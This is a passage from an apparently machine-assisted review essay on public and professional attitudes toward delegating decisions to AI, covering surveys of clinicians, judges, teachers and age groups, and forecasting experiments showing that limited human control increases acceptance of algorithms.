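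When the physicians had to choose which mattered more, 65.8% picked an AI system that does not affect their autonomy over one that delivers the results it promises. The researchers infer that these physicians want to be able to accept, change or veto each prescription. That inference is plausible, but the question did not describe a veto, and a physician could have been thinking of hospital managers or insurers who might use AI to dictate treatment.

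*Understanding Physician Attitudes Toward AI in Clinical Decision-Making* reports a smaller survey of 201 physicians in Saudi Arabia. In it, 82.1% trusted AI's recommendations at least partly, and 63.7% thought AI would always need human oversight. At least 45.8% must have held both views, so distrust of today's systems is not the only reason doctors want to stay involved.

Nurses tend to keep assessment, emergencies and emotional conversations for themselves. In *Intention to Use Large Language Models Among Clinical Nurses in China*, nurses who already knew or used language models accepted them for standardised, low-risk paperwork but rejected them for these three tasks. The intensive-care nurses in *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement* also opposed transferring clinical judgement to technology, though they were responding to scenarios and had little direct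 experience of such systems. That paper urges particular caution with medication, unstable patients and children.

In *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany about AI that could carry out whole workflows. They asked both groups the same questions, so the two professions can be compared directly. Both groups were fairly open to delegating scheduling and documentation, but warier about clinical work involving uncertainty, risk or professional judgement.

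Physicians and nurses differed mainly in how they described responsibility. Physicians talked about being accountable if a patient came to harm, while nurses talked about having to notice the AI's mistake, step in, and face the patient afterwards. Several participants expected that checking the AI's work would take up the time it saved them on paperwork. A nurse who has to verify every entry may reasonably decide that delegating the task is not worth it, even without a deeper objection to AI.

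### Judges, lawyers and teachers

No survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked judges which decisions they would refuse to delegate. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) cites a survey in which more than 60% of 112 US federal judges reported using at least one AI tool, and 30% used AI for legal research. It also describes guidance for New York's courts under which judges may delegate drafting, but not judgment. Some judges might privately prefer a stricter or looser rule.

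The closest evidence on courtroom work comes from interviews with 17 US public defence professionals, who represent people unable to pay for a lawyer (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*). The interviewees saw the most promise for AI in reviewing evidence, such as large volumes of digital records, and the least in representing clients in court and planning the defence. Client communication fell in between.

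In *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025), teachers who had used an automated grading system valued its quick first round of feedback. One high-school engineering teacher compared it to a new teaching assistant but still made the final grading decisions. Another comment was that students "want to know I'm reading their work". Feedback can show a student that an adult has paid attention, and a teacher who delegates it loses that, even if the comments are excellent.

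Workers' answers about delegation may depend on their workplace as well as their profession. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) covers 13 teachers. Four of the five private-school teachers had institutional support for using AI, while none of the six government-school teachers did. The two groups also differed in how the researchers classified their approach to quiz grading and student feedback, so a teacher's answer may partly reflect what the school allows.

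These studies cannot be used to rank the professions by how much they refuse, because the physicians in China answered questions about prescribing, the defence professionals discussed their whole job, the teachers were reviewing a product, and the managers were deciding whether to promote AI at all. The doctors, nurses and lawyers were all willing to let AI gather, record or sort information, but reluctant to let it decide what to do about a particular person.

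### Protecting good judgement or protecting standing

Professionals usually say they keep decisions for themselves because the people they serve would be worse off if a machine decided. They also have an interest in keeping these decisions, which bring them income, influence and respect. Professionals with either motive would give many of the same answers about what to delegate.

The Chinese physicians may have preferred autonomy over efficacy to protect their standing, or because autonomy lets them stop a dangerous prescription. *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy*, a small trial run of an interview guide, offers a clearer hint that standing matters. All the participants said AI should not replace physicians as clinical decision-makers, and most said it should not replace senior physicians in managing staff either. Concern for clinical judgement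 can't easily explain the second answer, because managing staff is not a clinical skill, though people may simply prefer a human boss.

Professionals with the most standing don't seem to resist AI the most, as might be expected if they were mainly defending that standing. Zhang and colleagues found that a physician's rank did not predict optimism about prescribing AI, whereas experience of using medical AI did. In the 844-task survey, workers with more than ten years' experience wanted slightly more automation than those with one or two years, and the highest earners wanted more than the lowest. Still, a chief physician's position may be too secure for AI to threaten, while a junior colleague has more to lose.

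Patients' views also suggest that concern for professional standing isn't the whole explanation. Patients have no medical careers to protect, yet many of Pew's respondents wanted a human to review AI's clinical work.

Another approach is to test whether professionals judge as well as they think. *Judge AI* (2026) gives a language model an experiment previously run on human judges and finds that the model followed the law more accurately than the judges had. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) cites earlier research in which decision trees with only a few cues accurately modelled British bail decisions. A judge who refuses to delegate bail decisions because every case needs individual attention may be giving each case less attention than she believes.

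Neither result settles whether a machine should judge. The model's strict approach to the law closely matched that of students, and few people would want students as judges. A rule that predicts most bail decisions can still fail in the unusual cases where discretion matters. Better tools also don't necessarily make better judges. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the research and conclude that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

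Performance tests show whether a refusal to delegate is justified, but not what motivates it. A judge can sincerely but wrongly believe that defendants are better off with her than with a machine. To study motives, researchers would have to vary one factor at a time.

Researchers could start with legal responsibility, which is a separate motive for keeping control. Several of the German clinicians expected to be blamed for whatever the AI did, which would give them good reason to keep control regardless of pride or skill. If doctors became much more willing to delegate once the hospital or the manufacturer was liable, fear of blame would explain part of their refusal.

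Researchers could also ask directly about status. Ranjit and colleagues included statements such as "I worry that letting go of this task could reduce my influence or visibility". They found no notable difference in the answers between tasks more and less exposed to AI. It would be more useful to compare the answers with the same workers' willingness to give up the task, after allowing for how well they think the AI would do it.

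The most revealing experiment might offer doctors the chance to hand a prescribing decision to an AI in half the questions and to a pharmacist in the other half, with the same success rate and liability in both cases. A doctor who accepts the pharmacist but refuses the AI objects to machines, while one who refuses both, even when their record is better than her own, is more likely to be protecting her position.

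## Age: where younger and older people differ

The results of two US surveys from 2026 seem to conflict on which age group is warier of AI. In a Johns Hopkins University poll, 41% of adults aged 18 to 29 viewed AI positively, compared with 18% of those aged 60 and over. But in Pew's healthcare survey, Yam and colleagues found that 45% of adults under 30 expected medical AI to worsen patients' health, up from 29% in 2022. Among people aged 65 and over, 26% expected it to worsen health and 42% expected it to improve health, up 8 points.

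### Liking AI and expecting harm from it

The poll results differ partly because the polls asked about different things. A student who likes using a chatbot for essays may not want one involved in her diagnosis, and older people are unusually hopeful about AI in medicine. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 63% of people aged 65 and over expected AI to benefit medical research, compared with 43% of those under 30.

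Subject matter doesn't fully explain the age difference, though, because young people are also more pessimistic about AI's general effects. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to harm society over the next 20 years, compared with 35% of those 65 and over. Almost equal shares expected a benefit (14% and 15%). Older people were much more likely to be unsure (21% against 8%), so a low share of positive answers among them doesn't necessarily mean they dislike AI.

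Young people also use AI more without necessarily trusting it. About 66% of adults under 30 use chatbots, compared with 23% of those 65 and over, and 27% get medical advice from them, compared with 11%. Someone could reasonably ask a chatbot about a rash but dislike her doctor using AI, because she can ignore the chatbot's answer and has less control over how her doctor uses AI.

Concern about jobs may be another reason for young people's pessimism. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 73% of adults under 30 expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 61% in 2024. Gallup found a similar rise in a single year, from 62% to 75%. A retired patient can benefit from a better diagnosis without competing with AI for work. However, people aged 30 to 49 worry more about their own jobs than people under 30 do. In Annenberg's spring survey,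 44% of the older group feared losing work or hours to AI, compared with 29% of the younger group.

Any resentment caused by pressure to use AI at work would not explain why the youngest are the most pessimistic. In November 2025, 58% or 59% of people in each age group under 60 used AI at work at least occasionally, compared with 37% of those 60 and over, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026). These figures don't show how many people used it because an employer told them to.

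### Scans, bosses, targets and taxis

Neither of the opening figures measures refusal to delegate. Pew's question about a person's own doctor using AI for things like diagnosis and treatment comes closer, although it measures discomfort rather than refusal. Pasquini reports that 68% of adults under 30 would feel uncomfortable, compared with 60% of those aged 30 to 49, 55% of those aged 50 to 64 and 57% of those 65 and over.

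Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,397 US adults whom they would rely on to read medical scans if AI had proved more accurate than a human. It also asked whether they would take a job in which an AI program assigned their tasks and set their schedule.

| Generation | Born | Scans: human only | Scans: AI only | Unwilling to have an AI supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
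| Gen Z | 1997–2008 | 11% | 2% | 82% |
| Millennials | 1981–1996 | 15% | 4% | 76% |
| Gen X | 1965–1980 | 11% | 2% | 83% |
| Baby Boomers | 1946–1964 | 12% | 2% | 80% |
| Silent Generation | 1928–1945 | 15% | 1% | 78% |

Age makes almost no difference to either kind of refusal. Most people in every generation wanted both AI and a human to read their scans. Fewer people in the oldest group chose this option, mainly because 12% of them gave no answer.

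Generations disagreed much more about military uses of AI. Among Gen Z, 69% opposed the military using AI to select targets and 24% supported it, while the Silent Generation supported it by 47% to 32%. Respondents were not told whether a human would approve each target. Gen Z also opposed military surveillance with AI, by 58% to 36%, while only 29% of the Silent Generation did. Since surveillance doesn't involve a machine deciding whom to kill, part of the gap probably comes from different attitudes to the military.

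With driverless cars, older people are the ones who refuse. In a July 2025 Marist Poll survey of 1,542 US adults, these shares said they were "not likely at all" to try a self-driving taxi:

- 13% of people aged 18 to 29
- 17% of people aged 30 to 44
- 36% of people aged 45 to 59
- 51% of people aged 60 and over

Pew Research Center's *Older Americans more wary than younger adults about prospect of driverless cars* found this age difference in 2022, and Neiss, in *Future of Transportation*, reports one in the same direction from an April 2026 survey.

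This seems to contradict Bishop (2026), who reports in *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* that few people of any age would feel comfortable in such a car. But a 25-year-old can be uneasy about a driverless taxi and still want to try one, while an equally uneasy 70-year-old may rule it out. Access may matter too. In the Marist survey, 31% of people in big cities were very likely to try a self-driving taxi, compared with 3% in small towns.

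The age pattern differs between cars and medicine, possibly because patients already leave much of the decision to a doctor, whereas experienced drivers would be giving up a task they do themselves. None of these polls tested that explanation.

There is less evidence on AI agents. Wheeler and colleagues surveyed 289 people on 45 tasks, from travel booking to emotional support, but about 90% of respondents were under 55. At most 28 were older, too few to show which tasks older people in particular would keep for themselves.

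### Age, generation and change over time

A difference between young and old can have three sources. With an age effect, people's views change as they grow older, perhaps because they see doctors more often. With a generation effect, people born around the same time keep a distinctive view for life. With a period effect, events change the views of people of all ages, as the arrival of ChatGPT might have done.

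These are hard to separate because each one follows from the other two:

age = year of survey − year of birth

A single survey can't distinguish an age effect from a generation effect at all, since every 70-year-old in it was born at about the same time. Repeated surveys help, but researchers still need some assumptions to separate the three. McClain and Park report six years of answers on whether AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited:

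| Year | Ages 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Between 2022 and 2023, concern rose by 13 to 16 points in every age group, which looks like a period effect. Similarly, in Ipsos's international AI Monitor (2026), nervousness rose in every market over five years, and almost all of the increase came in the first year, around the release of ChatGPT.

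Since 2024, concern has risen by 16 points among adults under 30, fallen by 9 among those aged 50 to 64, and stayed level among those 65 and over. The gap between the youngest and oldest groups has narrowed from about 20 points to 4. A fixed age effect can't explain this, because it would have kept the gap the same.

Nor can the arrival of a new, more worried generation fully explain it. About two twelfths of the people aged 18 to 29 in 2026 were under 18 in 2024. Suppose that all of these newcomers were more concerned than excited, and that the others had not changed from the 2024 average of 39%. The share for the whole group would then be:

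(10/12 × 39%) + (2/12 × 100%) ≈ 49%

The actual figure was 55%. Most likely, many people who were already adults in 2024 became more concerned, though sampling error could explain some of the difference. Something apparently changed young adults' minds in particular, and worry about jobs is a plausible cause. If they are still unusually concerned at 45, the difference will have become a generation effect.

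The medical question was asked only in 2022 and 2026. About a third of the under-30s in 2026 were too young for the first survey. They could account for the whole rise from 29% to 45% only if about 77% of them expected worse health, which is possible but unlikely. Two surveys also can't show what happened in between. Among people aged 50 to 64, for example, general concern rose 18 points and then fell 12 between 2021 and 2026, but the first and last figures alone would show only a slight increase.

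Interviewing the same people twice shows directly whether individuals changed their minds. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in early 2026 and again that summer, a gap too short for ageing or new generations to matter. Their opposition to local data centres rose by 12.5 points. The share expecting AI to harm the country fell by 1.4 points, which could easily be due to chance. Over a longer period, the panel's members would also grow older, which would again make the effects of ageing hard to separate from those of events.

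### Decisions older adults would keep

People over 65 vary widely in health and independence, though polls usually treat them as one group. Chang, Reig and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 older adults who considered themselves healthy and nine who had memory problems, each accompanied by a family carer, for *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent*. Participants looked at storyboards about a household "bot" and discussed what it should be allowed to do. In one, the bot locks the front door when a man with memory problems tries to leave while his wife is out shopping.

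The healthy participants mostly wanted an agent that did only what they told it to. Some would let it manage a budget, but others wanted it kept away from their money. A 74-year-old woman who checked her bank account almost every day wanted to keep doing so, and a 68-year-old man said an agent "needs to stay out of that".

They also expected to decide for themselves, perhaps with their families, when to stop driving. A 73-year-old woman thought she would notice when the time came. But her 92-year-old mother-in-law had knocked off about four side mirrors and stopped driving only when a mechanic refused to inspect her car. The woman thought her mother-in-law might have listened to an agent more than to her family, because it would be "like a stranger".

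Participants with memory problems wanted the agent to do more on their behalf. One 70-year-old woman suggested naming it in her legal paperwork while she could still decide, so it could represent her wishes about her last days. Sim and colleagues' participants in Singapore imagined a similar advocate. But people with memory problems also worried that the agent would tell their children about their driving, and several carers wanted to make the final decisions themselves.

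Age does not explain the contrast between the two groups. The participants with memory problems, who were readier to give an agent authority, averaged 70 years old, while the healthy participants averaged 74. Seven of the 16 "healthy" participants also reported memory problems on a questionnaire, which suggests that people's views of their own abilities mattered as well as their actual health. The comparison is imperfect because the storyboard characters were healthy for one group and had memory problems for the other.

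*Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (2025) reviews earlier research with similar findings. Many older adults preferred agents that only react, so that they could decide whether to engage. They also wanted to be able to switch an agent off and to oversee what it shared with healthcare providers. Younger people might well want the same things, so these preferences may not be due to age.

Some older people may turn down an agent because they doubt they could supervise it. EY's *How older generations are engaging with AI* (2026) cites British data showing that more than a third of older people could not do basic tasks such as setting up Wi-Fi or managing passwords. Better training or simpler controls might lead them to accept an agent, even if they still held the same view of which decisions belong to humans.

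### Age compared with education and experience

Experience with AI predicts general optimism better than age does. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 40% of light users and 29% of heavy users. The 25-point gap between non-users and heavy users is wider than the 17-point gap between the youngest adults (47%) and the oldest (30%).

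But experience can't explain why young people are more pessimistic, because they use AI more. A rough calculation applies the survey's average for each level of use to the mix of users in each age group:

| Age group | No use | Light use | Heavy use | Predicted to expect harm | Actually expect harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 15% | 48% | 37% | 38% | 47% |
| 65+ | 34% | 45% | 21% | 42% | 30% |

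Young adults are 17 points more pessimistic than the oldest group, although their AI use alone would predict that they are about 4 points less pessimistic. The gap between young and old people who use AI equally often is therefore probably about 21 points, assuming that use has the same relationship with pessimism at every age. This estimate doesn't show that using AI makes people more optimistic.

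Education and income seem to affect refusals at least as much as age does. On Quinnipiac's question about scans, 16% of people without a four-year degree wanted only a human, compared with 10% of those with one. The gap by income was wider, at 20% in households earning under $50,000 and 8% in those earning over $200,000. Generations differed less, ranging from 11% to 15%. Many people under 30 are still studying or have not reached their peak earnings, which may account for some of their discomfort with medical AI, but the published figures don't separate these influences.

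After Wheeler and colleagues adjusted for age, education and income together, people who had already used AI for a task wanted to delegate slightly more of it, by 0.16 points on a scale from 0 to 4. A one-point increase in trust in the agent was associated with a 0.47-point increase in how much people wanted to delegate. Age and other personal characteristics also predicted little in Brauner and colleagues' German survey.

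Outside the United States, most of the evidence on age concerns feelings about AI rather than refusals, so how well age predicts refusal there is largely unknown. Ipsos found younger people more nervous and less excited about AI across its international sample, so young Americans' unease is not just a reaction to their own country's politics or job market. In the United States, age is a good predictor of whether someone would rule out a driverless taxi, but it barely predicts whether they would want a human to help read their medical scan.

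## Loss of control: keeping a say, a veto or a human to turn to

In Quinnipiac's poll, most people in every generation wanted both AI and a human to read their medical scans. The question did not cover who would decide if the two disagreed. A patient might want software to examine every scan but still object to it making the final decision.

Wheeler and colleagues argue that people often want an AI agent to do much of a task while keeping the important decisions for themselves, an arrangement the researchers call bounded autonomy. Their November 2026 paper supports part of that claim, but few of their respondents explicitly asked to keep the decision.

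### Travel bookings and emotional support

The researchers described 45 tasks, five in each of nine areas of life. Each of the 289 respondents rated one randomly chosen task from every area, for a total of 2,601 ratings. Everyone first read that an AI agent is a program that can interpret inputs, make decisions and act independently to achieve a user's goals. They then said how much of each task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, from 0 ("None") through 2 ("A moderate amount") to 4 ("The entire amount").

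| Area | One of its five tasks | Average (0–4) |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | Booking flights and hotels | 2.40 |
| Communication | Scheduling appointments | 2.37 |
| Learning | Practising a language | 2.26 |
| Household | Checking for gas leaks or intruders | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | Cancelling unused subscriptions | 2.07 |
| Work | Reviewing job applicants | 1.96 |
| Physical health | Keeping track of medicines | 1.95 |
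| Creative work | Writing stories or articles | 1.93 |
| Mental health and emotional support | Finding ways to cope with stress | 1.51 |

"None" made up 31.8% of answers for mental health and emotional support, compared with 10.4% for travel. Everyone rated a task in every area, so this gap can't be due to warier people being given the emotional tasks.

Personal finance had about the same average score as household tasks, but more respondents than overall chose each extreme. The share who wanted no AI in their finances was 18.7%, compared with 16.0% overall, and the share who wanted to hand over the entire task was 17.0%, compared with 15.0% overall.

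The answers about learning suggest that many respondents did not take the question literally. An agent can't learn Spanish for someone, yet only 9.7% of these answers were "None", the lowest share of any area. One respondent wanted the AI to adapt to their level and track their progress, as a tutor would. People who chose "A lot" may therefore have meant a lot of help, so the scale is an imperfect measure of delegation.

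The sample was also young and friendly to AI. About 52% of respondents were under 35, and 54% used a language model at least daily. By comparison, Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 27% of US adults use AI daily. Wheeler and colleagues recruited some respondents through their own professional and personal networks and the rest through Prolific, an online survey platform. The order of the nine areas is more likely than the averages to hold for the wider public, because it would change only if people with less experience with AI ranked the areas differently.

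### Trust, fulfilment and other people's well-being

Wheeler and colleagues used a regression to estimate how respondents' other answers related to the amount they would delegate. They adjusted for the area of life and for respondents' backgrounds, and allowed for the fact that each person gave nine ratings. These are the estimated changes in delegation for a one-point increase in each answer, all on five-point scales:

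| Answer | Change in delegation |
|---|---|
| Trust in the AI agent to complete the task | +0.473 |
| Wish for the AI to lead if it worked in a team with a human | +0.200 |
| Expected financial savings | +0.074 |
| Worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling | −0.077 |
| Concern about privacy | +0.003* |
| Influence of the task on the well-being of people they care about | −0.019* |

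\* Not statistically significant.

A four-point rise from no trust to complete trust would raise delegation by about 1.9 points, while going from no worry about fulfilment to extreme worry would lower it by 0.3.

Trust also helps explain the difference between areas. It averaged 3.32 for travel and 2.49 for mental health, a gap of 0.83. If the coefficient also applies between areas, the predicted gap in delegation is:

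0.473 × 0.83 ≈ 0.39

The actual gap was 0.89, so differences in trust could account for a little under half of it. But as in Lubars and Tan's survey, trusting an agent to complete a task is close to being willing to let it do the task, which probably inflates the coefficient.

The result on other people's well-being is more surprising, since people might be expected to delegate less when a mistake could hurt someone they love. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.06 to +0.02, so even a four-point increase in the task's rated influence on others' well-being would probably lower delegation by no more than a quarter of a point. This doesn't show that people are indifferent to harming others. Respondents rated how much the task *influences* the well-being of people they care about, and choosing a film for the family does that without endangering anyone. The regression also holds trust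 constant, so if a father trusts an agent less because his child could get hurt, his reluctance would be counted as an effect of low trust.

### Why some people wanted little or no AI

Wheeler and colleagues asked for reasons whenever someone answered "None" or "A little", which happened in about a third of the ratings. Respondents could tick any of eight reasons or write their own. The options included serious mistakes, human judgement or oversight, empathy, discomfort about sharing the information the AI needs, a feeling that the task is too personal, and doubt that automation would bring much benefit.

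The paper does not report how many people chose each reason, so we can't tell whether fear of mistakes, loss of control or lack of empathy was the most common reason for refusing. Even with those counts, the option about judgement and oversight would be hard to interpret, because a respondent could tick it if she wanted to make the decision herself or if she wanted a qualified professional to make it.

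The other results indirectly suggest that concern about privacy is a poor explanation of where people refuse to delegate. It averaged 3.32 out of 5 for both mental health and personal finance, yet people refused any AI involvement in mental health far more often. It also had almost no association with delegation in the regression. Empathy better fits the low score for emotional support, and the effect of fulfilment suggests that some people keep tasks because they value doing them.

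Some refusals may have a simpler reason, which is that people benefit from doing the task themselves. The five mental health tasks included journaling, which the study described as writing about thoughts and feelings to process emotions and gain insight. Someone who delegates all of it to an agent gets a written page but does none of the reflecting. A person can refuse to do that without fearing mistakes or wanting control over the agent.

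### Do people hand over the work and keep the decision?

The evidence for bounded autonomy comes mainly from people's own words. Anyone who wanted the AI to do at least a little of a task could describe how they wanted it done. One researcher sorted 2,156 of these answers into eight categories, with some answers in more than one.

The most common category, with 66.2% of answers, covered requests for the AI to help, suggest, explain or work alongside the person. In 48.0%, people asked the AI to carry out the task or produce the finished result. Both kinds of request appeared together in 25.6%, which means the answers divide as follows:

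- assistance only: 66.2 − 25.6 = 40.6%
- autonomous execution only: 48.0 − 25.6 = 22.4%
- both: 25.6%
- neither: 100 − 40.6 − 22.4 − 25.6 = 11.4%

Only 8.8% of answers, or about 190, fell into a separate category in which people explicitly kept the right to review, approve, choose, override or make the final decision.

That figure casts some doubt on the claim by Wheeler and colleagues that many respondents combined AI execution with human involvement, "particularly through review, approval, or control over consequential decisions". Strictly, bounded autonomy requires a person to give the agent the work but keep the decision. At most 8.8% of answers could have explicitly described that arrangement, and the true share is lower if some of those respondents wanted only assistance.

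The claim seems more plausible if asking for help counts as keeping control. Someone who wants suggestions for coping with stress presumably expects to choose among them. But she is handing over little work, because she is asking for advice, which nearly every study finds more acceptable than delegation. The 25.6% who asked for both assistance and execution fit the claim better, although "help me book a flight" may just be a polite way of telling an agent to book one.

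The fact that people didn't mention approval is also weak evidence that they don't want it. The question was how the AI should perform the task, which gave them little reason to bring up approval. They may have assumed that an agent would check with them before spending their money. And those who answered "None", who may care most about control, were never asked the question. The 8.8% is best read as the share who cared enough about control to mention it unprompted.

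Wheeler and colleagues conclude that delegation has four dimensions: how much of the work the AI does, how involved the person stays, how much the AI leads, and who has authority over important actions. They asked respondents to rate only the first three, though a direct question about final authority would have helped.

Their question about leadership comes closest, and it gives the claim some support. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated how much they wanted the AI to lead at 2.65 on average. They rated how much of the work they would give it at 2.06 on a scale from 0 to 4, or 3.06 on a scale from 1 to 5. The two scales have almost the same labels, so respondents seem to have wanted AI to take on somewhat more of the work than of the leadership. The comparison is rough because the leadership question assumed a human would be on the team.

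The people who did mention control wanted it at different moments. One would let an agent find appointment times as long as it asked before confirming any. Another wanted an agent to cancel a subscription without asking and then provide proof. Proof only reveals a mistake that approval in advance could have prevented. That may be enough for a streaming service, which is easy to restart, but not for a message to an employer, which can't be taken back.

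### Decisions that others make about people

Most of the 45 tasks were things people would do for themselves, such as planning a commute. In July 2026, researchers at Rutgers instead asked 5,154 US adults about decisions that institutions make about people: hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on any of these without human supervision.

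This is much stronger evidence that people want a human to keep the decision, but it does not show that they want to hand the rest of the work to AI. Between 45% and 54%, depending on the decision, said that AI should have no part in it. Fewer would let AI assist without making the final call (34% for hiring and 26% for parole).

Part of the contrast probably comes from who gains control. Maya can dismiss her agent if it books bad flights, but a loan applicant can't dismiss the bank's software, and the person who supervises it works for the bank. Recruitment also differed between the two surveys. The Rutgers team used an online sample with quotas, then weighted the answers to match the US population. That sample is broader than Wheeler and colleagues' but still not random.

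People sometimes can't control whether they use AI. In the Rutgers survey, 31% of employed adults said their job required it.

### Being allowed to change the answer slightly

Surveys can show that people want control, but experiments are better at showing how much they need before they will use a machine. Dietvorst and colleagues gave people a forecasting task with real money at stake. Participants used nine facts about each of 20 American high-school students to estimate the student's percentile on a maths test. A student at the 60th percentile had done better than 60% of test-takers.

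Participants could rely on their own estimates or on those of a statistical model. They knew that the model was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. The researchers randomly varied how far people who chose the model could change its forecasts. A laboratory study had 288 participants and an online study had 816:

| Changes allowed | Chose the model, laboratory | Chose the model, online |
|---|---|---|
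| None | 32% | 47% |
| Up to 10 percentiles on every forecast | 76% | 71% |
| Up to 5 percentiles on every forecast | – | 71% |
| Up to 2 percentiles on every forecast | – | 68% |
| Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | – |

Letting people change the forecasts greatly increased the share who chose the model. The size of the permitted change made no detectable difference, so people who could move a forecast by two percentiles were about as willing to use the model as those who could move it by ten. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control over the result rather than greater control.

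The hope of a bigger bonus does not seem to explain why participants chose the adjustable model. If they had chosen it because they expected to improve the forecasts, a limit of ten percentiles should have attracted more people than a limit of two, but it did not. Participants also changed the forecasts by less than they were allowed to, on average by 5.0 percentiles with a limit of ten and by 1.3 with a limit of two.

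The researchers then tested whether people would keep using the model after seeing its mistakes, which is when algorithm aversion usually appears. In a third study, 818 people made ten forecasts using an assigned method, learned how well they had done, and chose a method for ten more. Those who had adjusted the model within ten percentiles were as satisfied as those who had adjusted it freely, and about half of each group chose the same method again.

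Having some control even seemed to make people more willing to give it up. Of those who could adjust the model's forecasts in the first round, 30% chose to use the model without any changes in the second, compared with 12% of those who had had to use its forecasts unchanged. But the people who could not adjust the forecasts had made no estimates of their own in the first round, so they had not yet discovered how bad they were at the task, which may explain part of the difference.

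People also want to adjust forecasts made by other people. In a further experiment with about 2,000 people, the forecasts came either from an algorithm or from an earlier participant with no special expertise. When people could change the forecasts by up to five percentiles, the share who used the algorithm's rose from 46% to 69%, and the share who used the other person's rose from 21% to 41%. Some people who seem to object to autonomous machines may therefore be objecting to leaving a result entirely to anyone else.

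### Real and token control

The two-percentile limit gave people very little power over their earnings. In the online study, participants earned 50 cents if their average error was within five percentiles, and ten cents less for each further five. With the model's usual error of 17.5, they would earn 20 cents. Suppose that someone adjusted every forecast by the full two percentiles, always in the right direction:

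17.5 − 2 = 15.5

An average error of 15.5 also earns 20 cents, so even perfect use of this control would usually have earned nothing extra. Yet offering it raised the share who chose the model by about 21 percentage points.

A company could exploit this by letting managers move each job applicant's computer-generated score by two points, knowing that the change would almost never affect who gets an interview. The managers would probably accept the system more readily, and the company could say that people remain in control. Nothing in the forecasting studies suggests that staff would demand more control.

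Dietvorst and colleagues did not deceive anyone, though. Before choosing, participants had to type a sentence stating what they could change. Workers and customers rarely get such a clear statement. A supervisor who has thirty seconds per case, or who never sees the reasons for a recommendation, can seldom use her veto well.

Tight limits on adjusting a model can also make people's forecasts more accurate. In the last round of the third study, participants who adjusted the model by no more than ten percentiles had an average error of 17.9, compared with 20.3 for those who adjusted it freely and 24.5 for those who relied on themselves. People chose among the methods, so better forecasters might have picked the limited one. But participants were randomly assigned to be offered either limited or free adjustment, and the groups offered limited adjustment did better. Most people who overruled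 the model heavily replaced good forecasts with worse ones.

This makes limited control attractive where only accuracy matters, as in predicting test scores. It is a worse guide to decisions in which having a say is valuable in itself. If a patient chooses between a treatment that prolongs her life and one that leaves her more comfortable, her choice can't be measured against a correct answer, and a rule that let her influence it only slightly would defeat the purpose of asking her.

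Many decisions also can't be adjusted slightly. A parole board either releases a prisoner or doesn't, so the only meaningful control is the power to reverse the decision. The laboratory participants who could overrule half of the forecasts came closest to having that power, and they chose the model about as often as those who could adjust every forecast a little. But they were predicting strangers' test scores for a bonus of at most five dollars. People might insist on a veto in every case when someone's freedom is at stake, and they might reject token control once they learned how little it changes. Researchers could test whether people would reject token control by showing participants beforehand that a two-percentile adjustment would not affect their bonus.

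### A legal right to a human

Someone who applies for benefits usually cannot adjust a model or veto its decision, but she can ask to talk to a person. In the 2026 Johns Hopkins poll, 79% of US adults wanted a legal right to deal with a human in medical care, 76% in legal proceedings and 74% in education. The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support* (2026) reports that more than 73% of the 2,122 respondents also wanted this right in benefits offices. Support crossed party lines and included the people who viewed AI most positively.

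These shares are close, even though a mistake in surgery can kill, unlike one in a school timetable. The pattern fits loss of control, since hospitals, courts, schools and benefits offices all make decisions that people find hard to escape. It fits less well with people wanting a human mainly to prevent disasters, because support should then have been much lower for education. The closeness could also come partly from respondents giving the same answer to every item on a list.

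People can want the right to turn to a human and still let AI do most of the work. A student might be content with automated marking for years and ask for a teacher only when a grade seems unfair. Participants in the forecasting studies behaved similarly. They insisted on being able to adjust the model, then used about half of the adjustment they were allowed.

People seem to object more strongly to AI deciding court cases. In the same poll, 81% did not trust AI to decide a court case and 76% wanted a right to a human in legal proceedings, so at least 57% held both views (81 + 76 − 100). For them, having a human to talk to may not be enough if a machine still delivers the verdict. But the court question was about trust, and a person could distrust an AI judge because they expect mistakes or because they think no machine should have that authority.

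A right to *interact* with a human may give people less than they expect. The bank employees in Lee and colleagues' interviews could do little more than explain the system's refusals. A law guaranteeing a conversation with such an employee would match the wording of the poll question but give the customer no more control. The right could change outcomes only if the human had access to the case and the authority to reverse the decision.

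Respondents also did not have to choose between a chatbot now and a human in three weeks, or between human staff and lower taxes. Most people will accept a right if they give up nothing for it, so the poll is better evidence that they dislike having no human alternative than of how much they would give up to have one.

### Little say over AI in medical care

Patients have less control over AI than they would like, and many don't know whether they have encountered it. In Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, published in August 2026, 53% of adults thought they had little or no say in whether a doctor or other provider uses AI in their care, while 17% thought they had a great deal or quite a bit.

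Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) reports that 63% of adults wanted more say, 21% were comfortable with what they had and 16% were not sure. Since 53% felt they had little or no say, at least 10% of adults wanted more without feeling that way.

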